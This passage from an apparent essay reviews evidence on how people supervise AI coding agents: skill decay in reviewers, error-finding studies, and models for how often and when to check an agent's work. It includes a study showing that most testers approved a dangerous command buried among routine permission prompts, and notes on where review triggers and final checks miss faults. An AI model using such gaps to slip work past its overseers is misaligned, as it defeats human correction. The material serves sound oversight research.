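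The argument applies to the engineer only if reviewing depends on skills that people maintain by writing code. Bainbridge's operator had to take the controls, often at short notice. The engineer can reject the change and tell the agent to write another, so she may never have to write the code herself, but she still has to recognise that the 24-hour rule is wrong.

### How quickly unused skills fade

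*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) is a meta-analysis of 189 results from 53 articles on how trained skills fade without practice. People lost almost nothing at first, but after more than a year they performed about 1.4 standard deviations below their level at the end of training. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who was average at the end of training would then score below about 92% of newly trained people. Skills that depend on thinking and accuracy faded more than physical skills and those that depend on speed.

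Reviewing billing fixes takes mostly thinking and accuracy, which puts the engineer at risk of losing skill. But the meta-analysis's figure of 1.4 standard deviations probably exaggerates her loss, because the people studied had stopped using a skill after training, whereas she has years of experience and still reads code every day.

Airline pilots are a closer comparison because their job includes supervising automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 of them fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and control the plane by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising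 a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

The pilots weren't given this test before they began relying on automation, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. Still, reviewing is more like recognising a failed instrument than like moving the controls. The link with mind-wandering also suggests that people who stay mentally engaged while supervising may keep some skills without hands-on practice.

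Developers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they stepped through code with a debugger less, read less documentation and reviewed fewer pull requests. They also said they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do, but found and fixed bugs about as much as they did without AI. These are their own impressions, but they are a reason not to assume that anyone who stops writing code gets more practice at reviewing it.

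### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that AI erodes an existing skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marked suspected growths on the screen and was switched on only on some days. The researchers compared examinations from the three months or so before the tool arrived with examinations done without AI in the three months after.

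The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can greatly affect how many adenomas they find. Detection rates also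 fell most at the two centres where they started highest, and an unusually high rate over three months is often followed by a more ordinary one.

With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had got worse and the tool made up for some of the decline. A change in the patients would explain the figure just as well.

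Even if the tool did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors did 648 examinations without AI in those three months, after decades of working without it. More plausibly, they had got used to the tool pointing things out and searched less actively when it was off, which is close to what Budzyń and colleagues propose. A lapse of attention could harm patients as much as a lost skill, but it might be much quicker to reverse.

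A Norwegian trial fits that idea. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
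|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed detectably better or worse after it stopped using the AI than before it started. The less experienced doctors seemed to keep some of their improvement, but this effect disappears when the analysis accounts for differences between the doctors, some of whom did very few examinations in the last phase. Trainees also improve with time, which could hide a loss of skill.

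Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unassisted work was measured, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may therefore be temporary. The two results also may not conflict, because the confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from about 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, calls the Polish result a "signal", the review's label for findings from single studies or from designs open to confounding. That seems right, and the Norwegian trial, which the review leaves out, is another reason for caution.

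### Learning a library with an AI assistant

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill is stronger because it includes a randomised experiment. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how well developers learned Trio, a library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. According to Anthropic's summary, the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio. They had 35 minutes to build two features. Some had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the whole answer on request, and the rest worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

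The AI group scored 50% on average, and the group without AI scored 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions. The people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, and the researchers suspect that this is how they learned to debug.

The average conceals large differences in how people used the assistant. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants into six groups.

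| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Left all the code to it | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then left the code to it | 4 | 35% | 22 |
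| Relied on it to debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The first three groups average 69% when weighted by group size, about the same as the people without AI, and the last three average 33%. So using AI doesn't necessarily prevent learning. But the 86% comes from only two people, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked follow-up questions may already have been more eager to learn.

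The four people who scored lowest asked plenty of questions, but mainly to get problems solved, and they were also the slowest. Their result should worry anyone who relies on AI to check AI's work. If the junior colleague handles every failed test by pasting the error message back to the agent, he may close many tickets without learning why the tests failed.

The quiz came minutes after the task, so it can't show what people would remember a month later or how skilled they would be after a year. It tested debugging and reading code, which reviewers need, but didn't include reviewing anyone's work.

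In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, either with a coding agent that edited the code directly or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, which left them to write most of the code. The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code. When they later had to add features without the agent, they did only slightly better than the chatbot group, and that advantage seems to have come from starting with better code.

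Seven of the agent's users accepted its changes file by file at some point, and they averaged 78% on the questions. The six who accepted changes by just sending the next prompt averaged 62%. The file-by-file reviewers also knew more about web programming beforehand, which may explain part of the gap. Even they scored below the chatbot group's average, so careful reviewing may not have given them the understanding that other students got from writing.

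That experiment measured students' grasp of one program, not a lasting skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a wider gap in the evidence. Controlled studies can measure learning only on a small scale, while companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they learned. Such evidence can't yet establish that AI is eroding learning across a whole profession.

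### Finding errors in code someone else wrote

People who can write code can't always find the faults in it. The closest measurement of fault-finding ability comes from *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026). The researchers gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small programming tasks, including an invoice calculator. Each person wrote one solution alone and another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of the third task. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked the participants to find them without running the code.

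| Code | Planted errors found | Average time spent | Share of marked errors that were wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

A person reviewing an agent's finished work probably falls between the second and third rows. The participants who used AI had to prompt a chatbot for a single method and get the result to pass the researchers' tests. Many people are less involved than that with an agent's pull request.

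Much of the difference comes from memory. Participants said they recognised 59% of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the code written with AI. Five also said that the mistakes they made while writing had taught them where to look, and a reviewer who never writes code doesn't learn from such mistakes either.

The experiment therefore measured people's knowledge of a particular program more than their general reviewing skill. But participants who rated their own coding ability higher also found errors faster, taking 37% less time per error for each additional point on a five-point scale. Experience with AI tools made no detectable difference. *Looks Fine to Me* had a similar result for silent defects. Both studies compare people who already differ in skill, so they can't show that skilled people would get worse if they stopped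 coding.

To learn how skill changes when people review more than they do, researchers would have to spend a year or more following people who mostly review, and test them with planted defects along the way. The studies described here address parts of the question, but none did this.

### The skills a silent defect calls for

Some skills may not be worth keeping. Few programmers today could do their job in machine code, and that rarely matters. Anthropic concedes in its summary of the Trio experiment that remembering exactly how to write a function will become less important as AI tools spread. If the engineer forgets how to sort a list in Python, she can ask an AI tool.

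Anthropic's study of expertise in Claude Code sessions supports this view. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached "verified success" 34% of the time, and people in other jobs 29%. Knowledge of the task made a bigger difference. Across all sessions, novices at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, while people with at least intermediate knowledge did so 28 to 33% of the time. An accountant who knows which rules a script must enforce can apparently direct an agent almost as well as a programmer.

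But an AI model judged that success from the transcript, using evidence such as passing tests and the user's approval. The billing fix passed its tests, so the session could have counted as a verified success if the engineer had thanked the agent and approved the change. The study shows that people without a coding background can get work finished, but not whether they notice when it is wrong.

To catch the missing bill, the engineer needs to know her customers, read the rule, and think of a case that would break it.

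An agent could help her read the rule, since agents can usually explain in plain English what a piece of code compares. Thinking of the case that breaks the rule is harder to delegate, because the agent has no information about the café chain. When participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed a defect, this was the step they had most often skipped. Finding the errors in Oertel and colleagues' experiment did not require this step, because someone could find a wrong plus sign by comparing the code with the description. That comparison would not reveal the problem with the 24-hour rule, which does exactly what the agent intended.

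So it is probably fine for the engineer to lose some of her fluency in writing code, as long as she still knows the customers and can imagine how a rule might go wrong. But she may have picked up that knowledge while building the invoice system and answering complaints about it. If agents now do both, she will keep what she knows for a while, but the junior colleague will have few chances to learn it.

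Reviewing might also build judgement. Someone who reviews 40 changes a month sees more designs, and more ways for them to fail, than someone who writes five. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* improved during the study, but they had feedback as well as practice, and reviewers who get no feedback may only learn to approve changes faster.

### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues are much more pessimistic, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who approve an agent's work have fewer occasions to look for evidence, question an answer or work something out, so they get worse at all three. They also describe a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes the next review worse.

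They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions across many steps that the user has to follow and authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt fast enough while agents keep improving. In response to the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, they accept that these would help but argue that a person whose judgement has weakened will get less out of any explanation.

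The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it. The claim about skill also goes further than the evidence. Shen and Tamkin's participants were learning something new, and the Polish doctors were examining patients themselves, so neither group lost skill by overseeing an agent. A safer claim is that people learn less when AI does the thinking for them, and that experienced people might also lose some skill or attention.

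### Rotation, friction and practice

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, several of which deal directly with skill, but test none of them. Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and doing it without. Deliberate friction makes people think before they approve, for example by having them record their own view before they see the agent's. Regular exercises without AI keep the underlying skill in use. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible.

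For rotation, the paper cites *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996). In that flight simulation, people who took back an automated task for ten minutes noticed more of the automation's failures afterwards. This is evidence that a spell of manual work restores attention, but the half-hour sessions were too short to show much about skill over months.

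Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that friction has a practical drawback, since early evidence suggests that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI. Reviewers who have to answer a question before every approval may type anything just to dismiss it.

They also suggest planting known errors in agents' work and treating a missed one as a sign that the reviewer needs a break or retraining. Planted errors would give reviewers the feedback they normally lack. But managers could also use the results to rank staff, and reviewers who knew this might hunt for the planted errors and neglect everything else.

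The argument for practice is the strongest, because skills fade without use, but no one has tested whether it helps people who review agents. A company could test this by randomly assigning half of its developers to write one fix a week without AI for six months. At the end, all the developers would review the same set of changes, some with silent defects. If both groups caught the same number of defects, the weekly fix would be hard to justify as training for reviewers.

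Practising the skill that the review requires might be better. Before opening the agent's change, the engineer could take five minutes to write down what makes two invoices duplicates, along with a pair of invoices that a poorly written rule would misclassify. The junior colleague could do the same and compare his answer with hers, which may be how he first hears about the café chain.

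## How often to check

Five minutes of preparation before each review adds up to ten minutes a day if the engineer reviews twice a day. If she reviews every quarter of an hour, it takes a third of her time, and she might as well write the billing fix herself. But if she leaves the agent alone until evening, she may come back to eight hours of work that all depends on the 24-hour rule. In the 1960s, researchers were already studying how often people should check, mostly for people who watched instruments.

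### How long a supervisor should wait

*On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gives a Bayesian procedure for deciding how long the supervisor of a process should wait between samples, or looks at its current state. Sheridan assumed that the supervisor resets the controls after each sample, using the best information available. Before taking a sample, the supervisor estimates how much it is likely to improve the next decision.

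Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, explains the reasoning behind it. Suppose someone supervises a tank of hot liquid. A minute after reading the thermometer, she can predict the temperature well. Hours later the reading is nearly useless, and her best guess is the tank's usual temperature. But each reading costs her time, and she pays that cost less often if she waits longer. In Moray's version of the rule, she should look again when

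V(T) − C/T

is at its highest. T is the time since her last look, V(T) is what that look is still worth, and C is the cost of looking.

People don't follow such rules exactly. In *Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972), people predicted a randomly varying signal, paying for each sample and losing more the further their predictions were from the signal. They tended to avoid long intervals between samples even when a long interval was best. *Costly information sampling* (2019) reports a similar result from a pointing task in which information cost money. People adjusted correctly when the costs changed, but almost all of them gathered more information than the best strategy required.

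Those experiments are weak evidence that people also check their agents too often, because the cost of a sample and the penalty for a mistake were part of the task. An engineer notices the ten minutes she spends on a review, but she may never learn about the defect another review would have caught, so she could easily check too little.

Someone running several agents also has to decide how often to check each one. In experiments from the 1960s, John Senders had five students watch six dials whose pointers moved at different speeds. In theory, a person needs to look at least twice per cycle to keep track of a pointer's movement. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) reports that the students looked at the slowest dial about three times as often as the theory required and at the fastest only half as often. One suggested explanation is that they forgot what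 the slow dials had shown. Eisma and colleagues repeated the experiment with 86 people and got very similar results. Someone running five agents might likewise waste checks on one that has barely moved and neglect one that is making decisions every minute.

### A formula for the review interval

A wrong reading from the tank does no further harm once the supervisor has corrected it, but an agent can spend hours building on a mistake. A simple model shows how this affects the best interval. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. The average cost per hour of agent work is

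C/T + λkT/2

T is the number of hours between reviews, and C is the time one review takes. The agent makes λ errors per hour, and each error causes k hours of rework for every hour the agent builds on it. An error can occur at any point between two reviews, so the agent builds on it for half the interval on average, or T/2 hours.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when

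T = √(2C/(λk))

Suppose a review takes 10 minutes, the agent makes 0.1 errors an hour, and each hour built on an error causes 20 minutes of rework. The best interval between reviews is then about 3.2 hours.

| Hours between reviews | Review time per hour of work | Rework per hour of work | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 20 min | 0.5 min | 20.5 min |
| 1 | 10 min | 1 min | 11 min |
| 2 | 5 min | 2 min | 7 min |
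| 3.2 | 3.2 min | 3.2 min | 6.3 min |
| 5 | 2 min | 5 min | 7 min |
| 10 | 1 min | 10 min | 11 min |

The total changes little between two and five hours, so the engineer doesn't need a precise error rate. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total by only 25%. The best interval also changes slowly with the error rate because of the square root. If the agent made a quarter as many errors, the interval would only double, to 6.3 hours.

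These are hours of agent work, so any time the agent spends waiting for her doesn't count.

### Adding the cost of lost context

The formula leaves out R(T), the time the engineer needs to rebuild context after an interval T. We assume R(T) starts at zero, because someone who hasn't been away has nothing to rebuild. Including it adds R(T)/T to the hourly total, which favors longer intervals if that ratio falls as T grows and shorter ones if it rises.

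The table shows three cases. In each, rebuilding takes five minutes after an hour, but it grows at different rates after that.

| How rebuilding time grows | After 1 hour | After 4 hours | Best interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With the square root of T | 5 min | 10 min | 3.9 hours |
| In proportion to T | 5 min | 20 min | 3.2 hours |
| With the square of T | 5 min | 80 min | 1.3 hours |

In the middle case, checking more often doesn't reduce the total time spent rebuilding context, which may be surprising. If rebuilding takes five minutes for every hour of agent work, the engineer spends those five minutes whichever interval she chooses.

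Which case applies depends on what she has to rebuild. Her memory of the goal fades quickly and then levels off, which favours longer intervals. The number of new decisions she has to learn about probably grows roughly in proportion to the agent's work. Rebuilding time could grow faster than that if the decisions depend on one another, because she then has to work out how later ones follow from earlier ones. Some tasks, such as finding the right session and opening the files, take time however short the interval is. That time belongs in C and makes the best interval longer.

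Longer intervals may also make her miss more errors, perhaps because she has more to read in one sitting. Suppose a missed error takes up five more hours than one she catches, and each additional hour between reviews raises her chance of missing it by five percentage points. If she spends no time rebuilding context, the best interval falls from 3.2 hours to 2. If the chance of a miss is the same at every interval, the extra five hours don't change the best interval.

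### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

The square-root formula treats every hour of work alike. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed model for choosing the steps after which an agent should stop and ask its user to check. The model is based on observations of eight people supervising commercial agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. A common fault was a mismatch between the agent's activity list and its actions. In one case the list gave July 4 as the start date of a trip, but the screenshot showed July 9.

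When the final result was wrong, people usually went back to the start and read forward until they found the first mistake. Zhou and colleagues divide this process into four parts. The user first confirms whether the latest result is right. If it is wrong, she diagnoses the problem by inspecting each step since her last successful check. She then corrects the agent, and it redoes the work from the faulty step onward.

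In the model, each step has its own chance of being right, and once one step is wrong, everything after it counts as wrong. The program starts with the last step and works backwards. At each step, it compares the possible places for the next check by adding up the expected time for confirming, diagnosing, redoing and finishing the task. It leaves out the time spent explaining corrections, because the user has to correct every error no matter when she finds it.

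The worked example has five steps, whose chances of success are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time.

| Next step for the agent | Next check comes after |
|---:|---:|
| Step 1 | Step 2 |
| Step 2 | Step 3 |
| Step 3 | Step 5 |

If the agent makes no mistakes, the user therefore checks twice, after steps 2 and 5. The middle row applies only if she finds at the first check that step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong. The agent then redoes step 2 and continues to step 3 before she checks again.

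The first check comes early because the first two steps are the least reliable. Under the model, this schedule has an expected cost of about 7.5 units, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. These totals leave out the agent's first attempt at each step.

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedules with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image or played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task once with intermediate checks and once with only a final check. The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Most of the time saved came from redoing less work. Each check was also 38% quicker, since people had only the latest steps to consider. Of the 48 people, 39 (81%) said they preferred intermediate checks.

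Intermediate checks cut task time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by 2% when it went wrong in the middle. When the error came late, they increased task time by 4.5%, because the early checks had found nothing and there was little work to redo.

### When the agent is more reliable

The 13.54% figure comes only from tasks that contained an error. Each person also did one task without an error, so that they wouldn't expect one every time, but the comparison didn't include it. When an agent makes no mistakes, intermediate checks only add time. The average time saved in ordinary use would therefore be smaller, and with a reliable agent the checks could take more time than they save.

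Zhou and colleagues assumed that an agent gets each step right 87.5% to 93% of the time, which gives it roughly a one-in-three chance of finishing a task of 8 to 16 steps without an error. They cite success rates of around 30% on multi-step tasks and mention GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, models from 2023 and 2024. Current agents do much better on many tasks of this kind, so schedules based on those rates would interrupt people too often.

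The best schedule in the model depends on how reliable the agent is. When Zhou and colleagues raised the chance of success to 99% per step in a 16-step task, the best schedule had only one check, at the end. Such an agent would still get about 15% of these tasks wrong. One check is enough in the model because the model minimises time and assumes that the user always recognises a wrong result, which the engineer in the billing case might not do.

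Even in the small study that inspired the model, people missed an error in five of the 40 trials. Some had seen something odd in the cooking game but expected the agent to fix it later. The model also assumes that a correct result at one step means all the earlier steps were correct. But the engineer could confirm that the tests pass without learning anything about the rule the agent chose an hour before.

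The participants also waited at the screen, so they had little context to rebuild. A person returning from an hour of meetings would take longer over each check, and in the model a longer confirmation time leads to fewer checks. The study is good evidence that an early check can save rework when an agent is likely to go wrong, but it can't show how often someone should come back from other work.

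Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, reach a similar conclusion about early checks by a different argument. They consider an agent that produces a document or website in stages for someone who can review only a few of them. The agent's understanding of what the person wants gets less accurate with each stage since the last review. Later reviews also take longer because there is more to read. Under these and some other assumptions, they prove that the gaps between reviews should never shrink as the work goes on.

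If every review took the same time, equal gaps between reviews would limit errors best, because the harm from a gap grows faster than its length. Since later reviews take longer, it is better to move reviews towards the start. Luo and Ding report that their experiments with literature reviews and websites support this principle. Moving reviews earlier may not suit a task whose riskiest step comes at the end, such as releasing the billing change, because the model assumes that the agent's understanding declines in the same way after every review.

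### Frequent checks that catch little

The formula assumes that reviews are equally good however often they happen. In research published in August 2026, Anthropic tested a very frequent kind of check, the prompt that asks a user to approve a single command. It hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew Anthropic was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one ordinary permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command.

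Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, caught it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A developer can easily see 50 prompts in a day, so approving each command separately may protect her very little by the afternoon.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it used the study to justify replacing most permission prompts with its own automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to worry about damage than most developers do. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

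The fall from 17% to 5% could reflect differences between testers rather than a decline in each tester's attention. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If people who approved commands without reading them got through more prompts, they would have been overrepresented in the late group. Anthropic could rule this out by randomly choosing, before each session, whether the dangerous command would be the fifth or fiftieth prompt, and counting everyone who started.

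In ordinary use, people reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may well be true, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. Most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful reviewer would reject few of them. A plan can be safe and still not be what the user wants, and rejecting it is an easy way to ask for something different. To compare how well people review each, researchers would need to know how many plans and commands deserved rejection.

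Dangerous commands are also rare, which makes them harder to notice. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner. These percentages don't carry over to reviewing, because a defect in code doesn't stand out the way a tool in a picture can. But a reviewer who has approved 50 harmless commands has a similar reason to stop looking closely.

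Moray describes a more extreme risk for people who monitor many instruments. If an instrument almost never shows a problem, they may treat the chance of one as zero and stop looking at it. He thought practice would make this worse, because checks that find no problem bring no reward. An engineer who has checked the agent's database changes 40 times without finding an error could stop checking them for the same reason.

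Less frequent but more careful reviews can therefore be the better choice. With the same invented numbers as before, suppose each 10-minute review has a 50% chance of catching any error present, even one that earlier reviews missed. An error then survives for an average of one and a half intervals instead of half of one. The best interval is 1.8 hours, and reviews and rework together take 11 minutes per hour of work. If a 20-minute review catches every error, the best interval is 4.5 hours and the total falls to 8.9 minutes per hour of work.

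Assuming that each review is a fresh chance to catch a mistake makes short reviews look more effective than they are. Someone who approved the 24-hour rule at eleven o'clock is unlikely to read it again at one. Permission prompts don't provide a second chance, since each command normally appears once and then runs.

### Four kinds of schedule

So far, the interval between reviews has depended mainly on elapsed time or the number of steps. A team can also schedule reviews at random or tie them to risks or stages of the work.

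| Schedule | When the engineer reviews | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Every three hours of agent work | A bad release ten minutes after a review |
| Random | On one finished change in ten, drawn by lot | Most errors in the other nine |
| Risk-triggered | When the agent wants to alter customer data | A bad rule that looks like routine code |
| Milestone | After the plan, and again before release | Work between the two that neither review covers |

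Reviews at fixed intervals are easier for busy people to plan around. Irregular checks require people to keep track of when the next one is due, and Moray cites evidence that people use fixed intervals more efficiently in some tasks. But an agent can make one decision in the first hour and forty in the second, so a schedule based on the amount of work would be better in this respect than one based on time.

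Random reviews are best for finding out how often the agent is wrong, because they include changes that don't look suspicious. They don't stop many errors, though, since someone who reads one change in ten will catch at most about a tenth of the errors.

Inspectors also use random checks to deter bad work. *A Note on Strategic Sampling in Agencies* studies how to design samples when deterrence matters more than finding faults afterwards. Deterrence works only if the worker would behave differently when expecting an inspection. If an agent misunderstands what a duplicate invoice is, the chance of a review won't correct that.

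Checking at random times may also slow the work less than expected. Zhou and colleagues simulated schedules in which every step had the same chance of becoming a checkpoint, running each schedule 5,000 times. The task took only slightly longer with the best random schedule than with their own schedule. When all steps are equally risky, choosing the right number of checks apparently matters more than placing them perfectly. But when the simulated task had a cluster of unreliable steps, their model put more checks there.

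### Reviews triggered by risk

People often time their next check by what they have just seen. In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) proposed that how soon someone looks at an instrument again depends on its last reading. A pointer close to its limit needs another look sooner than one far from it. Senders could not test this because the equipment did not record eye movements together with the pointers' positions. Eisma and colleagues recorded both, and found that people looked at a dial depending on its pointer's angle and speed rather than at regular intervals.

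*Variable sampling interval control strategies for a process control problem* (1995), a thesis on industrial processes, notes that control becomes more efficient if the time between samples can vary with the data. The equivalent for an AI agent is to continue through routine steps and call the engineer when something unusual happens.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes two ways to decide when a person reviews an agent's work. Developers can specify in advance which actions need a person's approval, or the software that coordinates the agents can request a review when it detects odd behaviour or rising costs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends choosing the points for human decisions according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Under either approach, an agent could edit test files freely but would have to ask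 before deleting invoices.

A pointer shows how close it is to the limit, but an agent's work often gives no such sign. The 24-hour rule is a few lines of ordinary code that a program looking for dangerous commands would not flag. The quality of the trigger therefore matters as much as the quality of the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A plausible reason is that the second gave better warning of which work was likely to be wrong.

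To reduce this problem, Moray suggested that a computer could record which instruments the operator had examined and remind her of any she had ignored for a long time. A review tool could do the same for parts of the agent's work that had never triggered a check. The engineer would then look at the invoice rules occasionally, even if they never set off an alarm.

### Reviews at milestones

A milestone gives the reviewer something complete to judge. Halfway through the billing fix, the engineer might find failing tests that the agent is about to repair, and waste time on them. Once the agent has a plan, she can check whether it has understood the problem. Mistakes are also easiest to correct then, because the agent hasn't built anything on them yet.

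Zhou and colleagues suggest that agents show people a structured plan before they start, since early errors often come from poorly communicated goals. For the billing fix, the plan would have to include the agent's definition of a duplicate. A plan to "find duplicates and remove them" would pass review, and the agent could still choose the 24-hour limit afterwards.

A final review alone is a weak safeguard. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by looking only at its output, so they have to supervise the agent while it works. This argument is strongest for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to every customer. It is weaker for a code change that isn't live yet, because the engineer can still examine and reject it at the end. She should also review the plan, mainly to avoid wasted work.

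Many teams intervene much sooner. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study of 86 deployed systems found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Ten steps could cover a whole task or a small part of one, so the figure doesn't show whether those interventions came at sensible points.

The schedules work well together because their weaknesses differ. The engineer could review the definition of a duplicate before the billing agent writes any code, require approval for changes to customer data, and review the whole change before release. She could also pick a few routine changes at random each month and read them as carefully as the important ones. If the agent worked for half a day without reaching a milestone or triggering a check, a timer could alert her to check in.

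### Evidence for checking less often

The Singapore Consensus recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. In the simple model, the engineer could double her interval from 3.2 to 6.3 hours if the error rate fell from 0.1 to 0.025 an hour. By the rule of three, she would need to review about 120 hours of work without finding an error to put the 95% upper bound on the rate at 0.025. That would take 38 reviews at her current interval. If she catches only half of the errors, she would need 240 hours.

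For an agent that works eight hours every weekday, that is three weeks in the first case and six in the second. If the model were updated every two months and she had to start again each time, she could use the longer interval for only a few weeks at a time.
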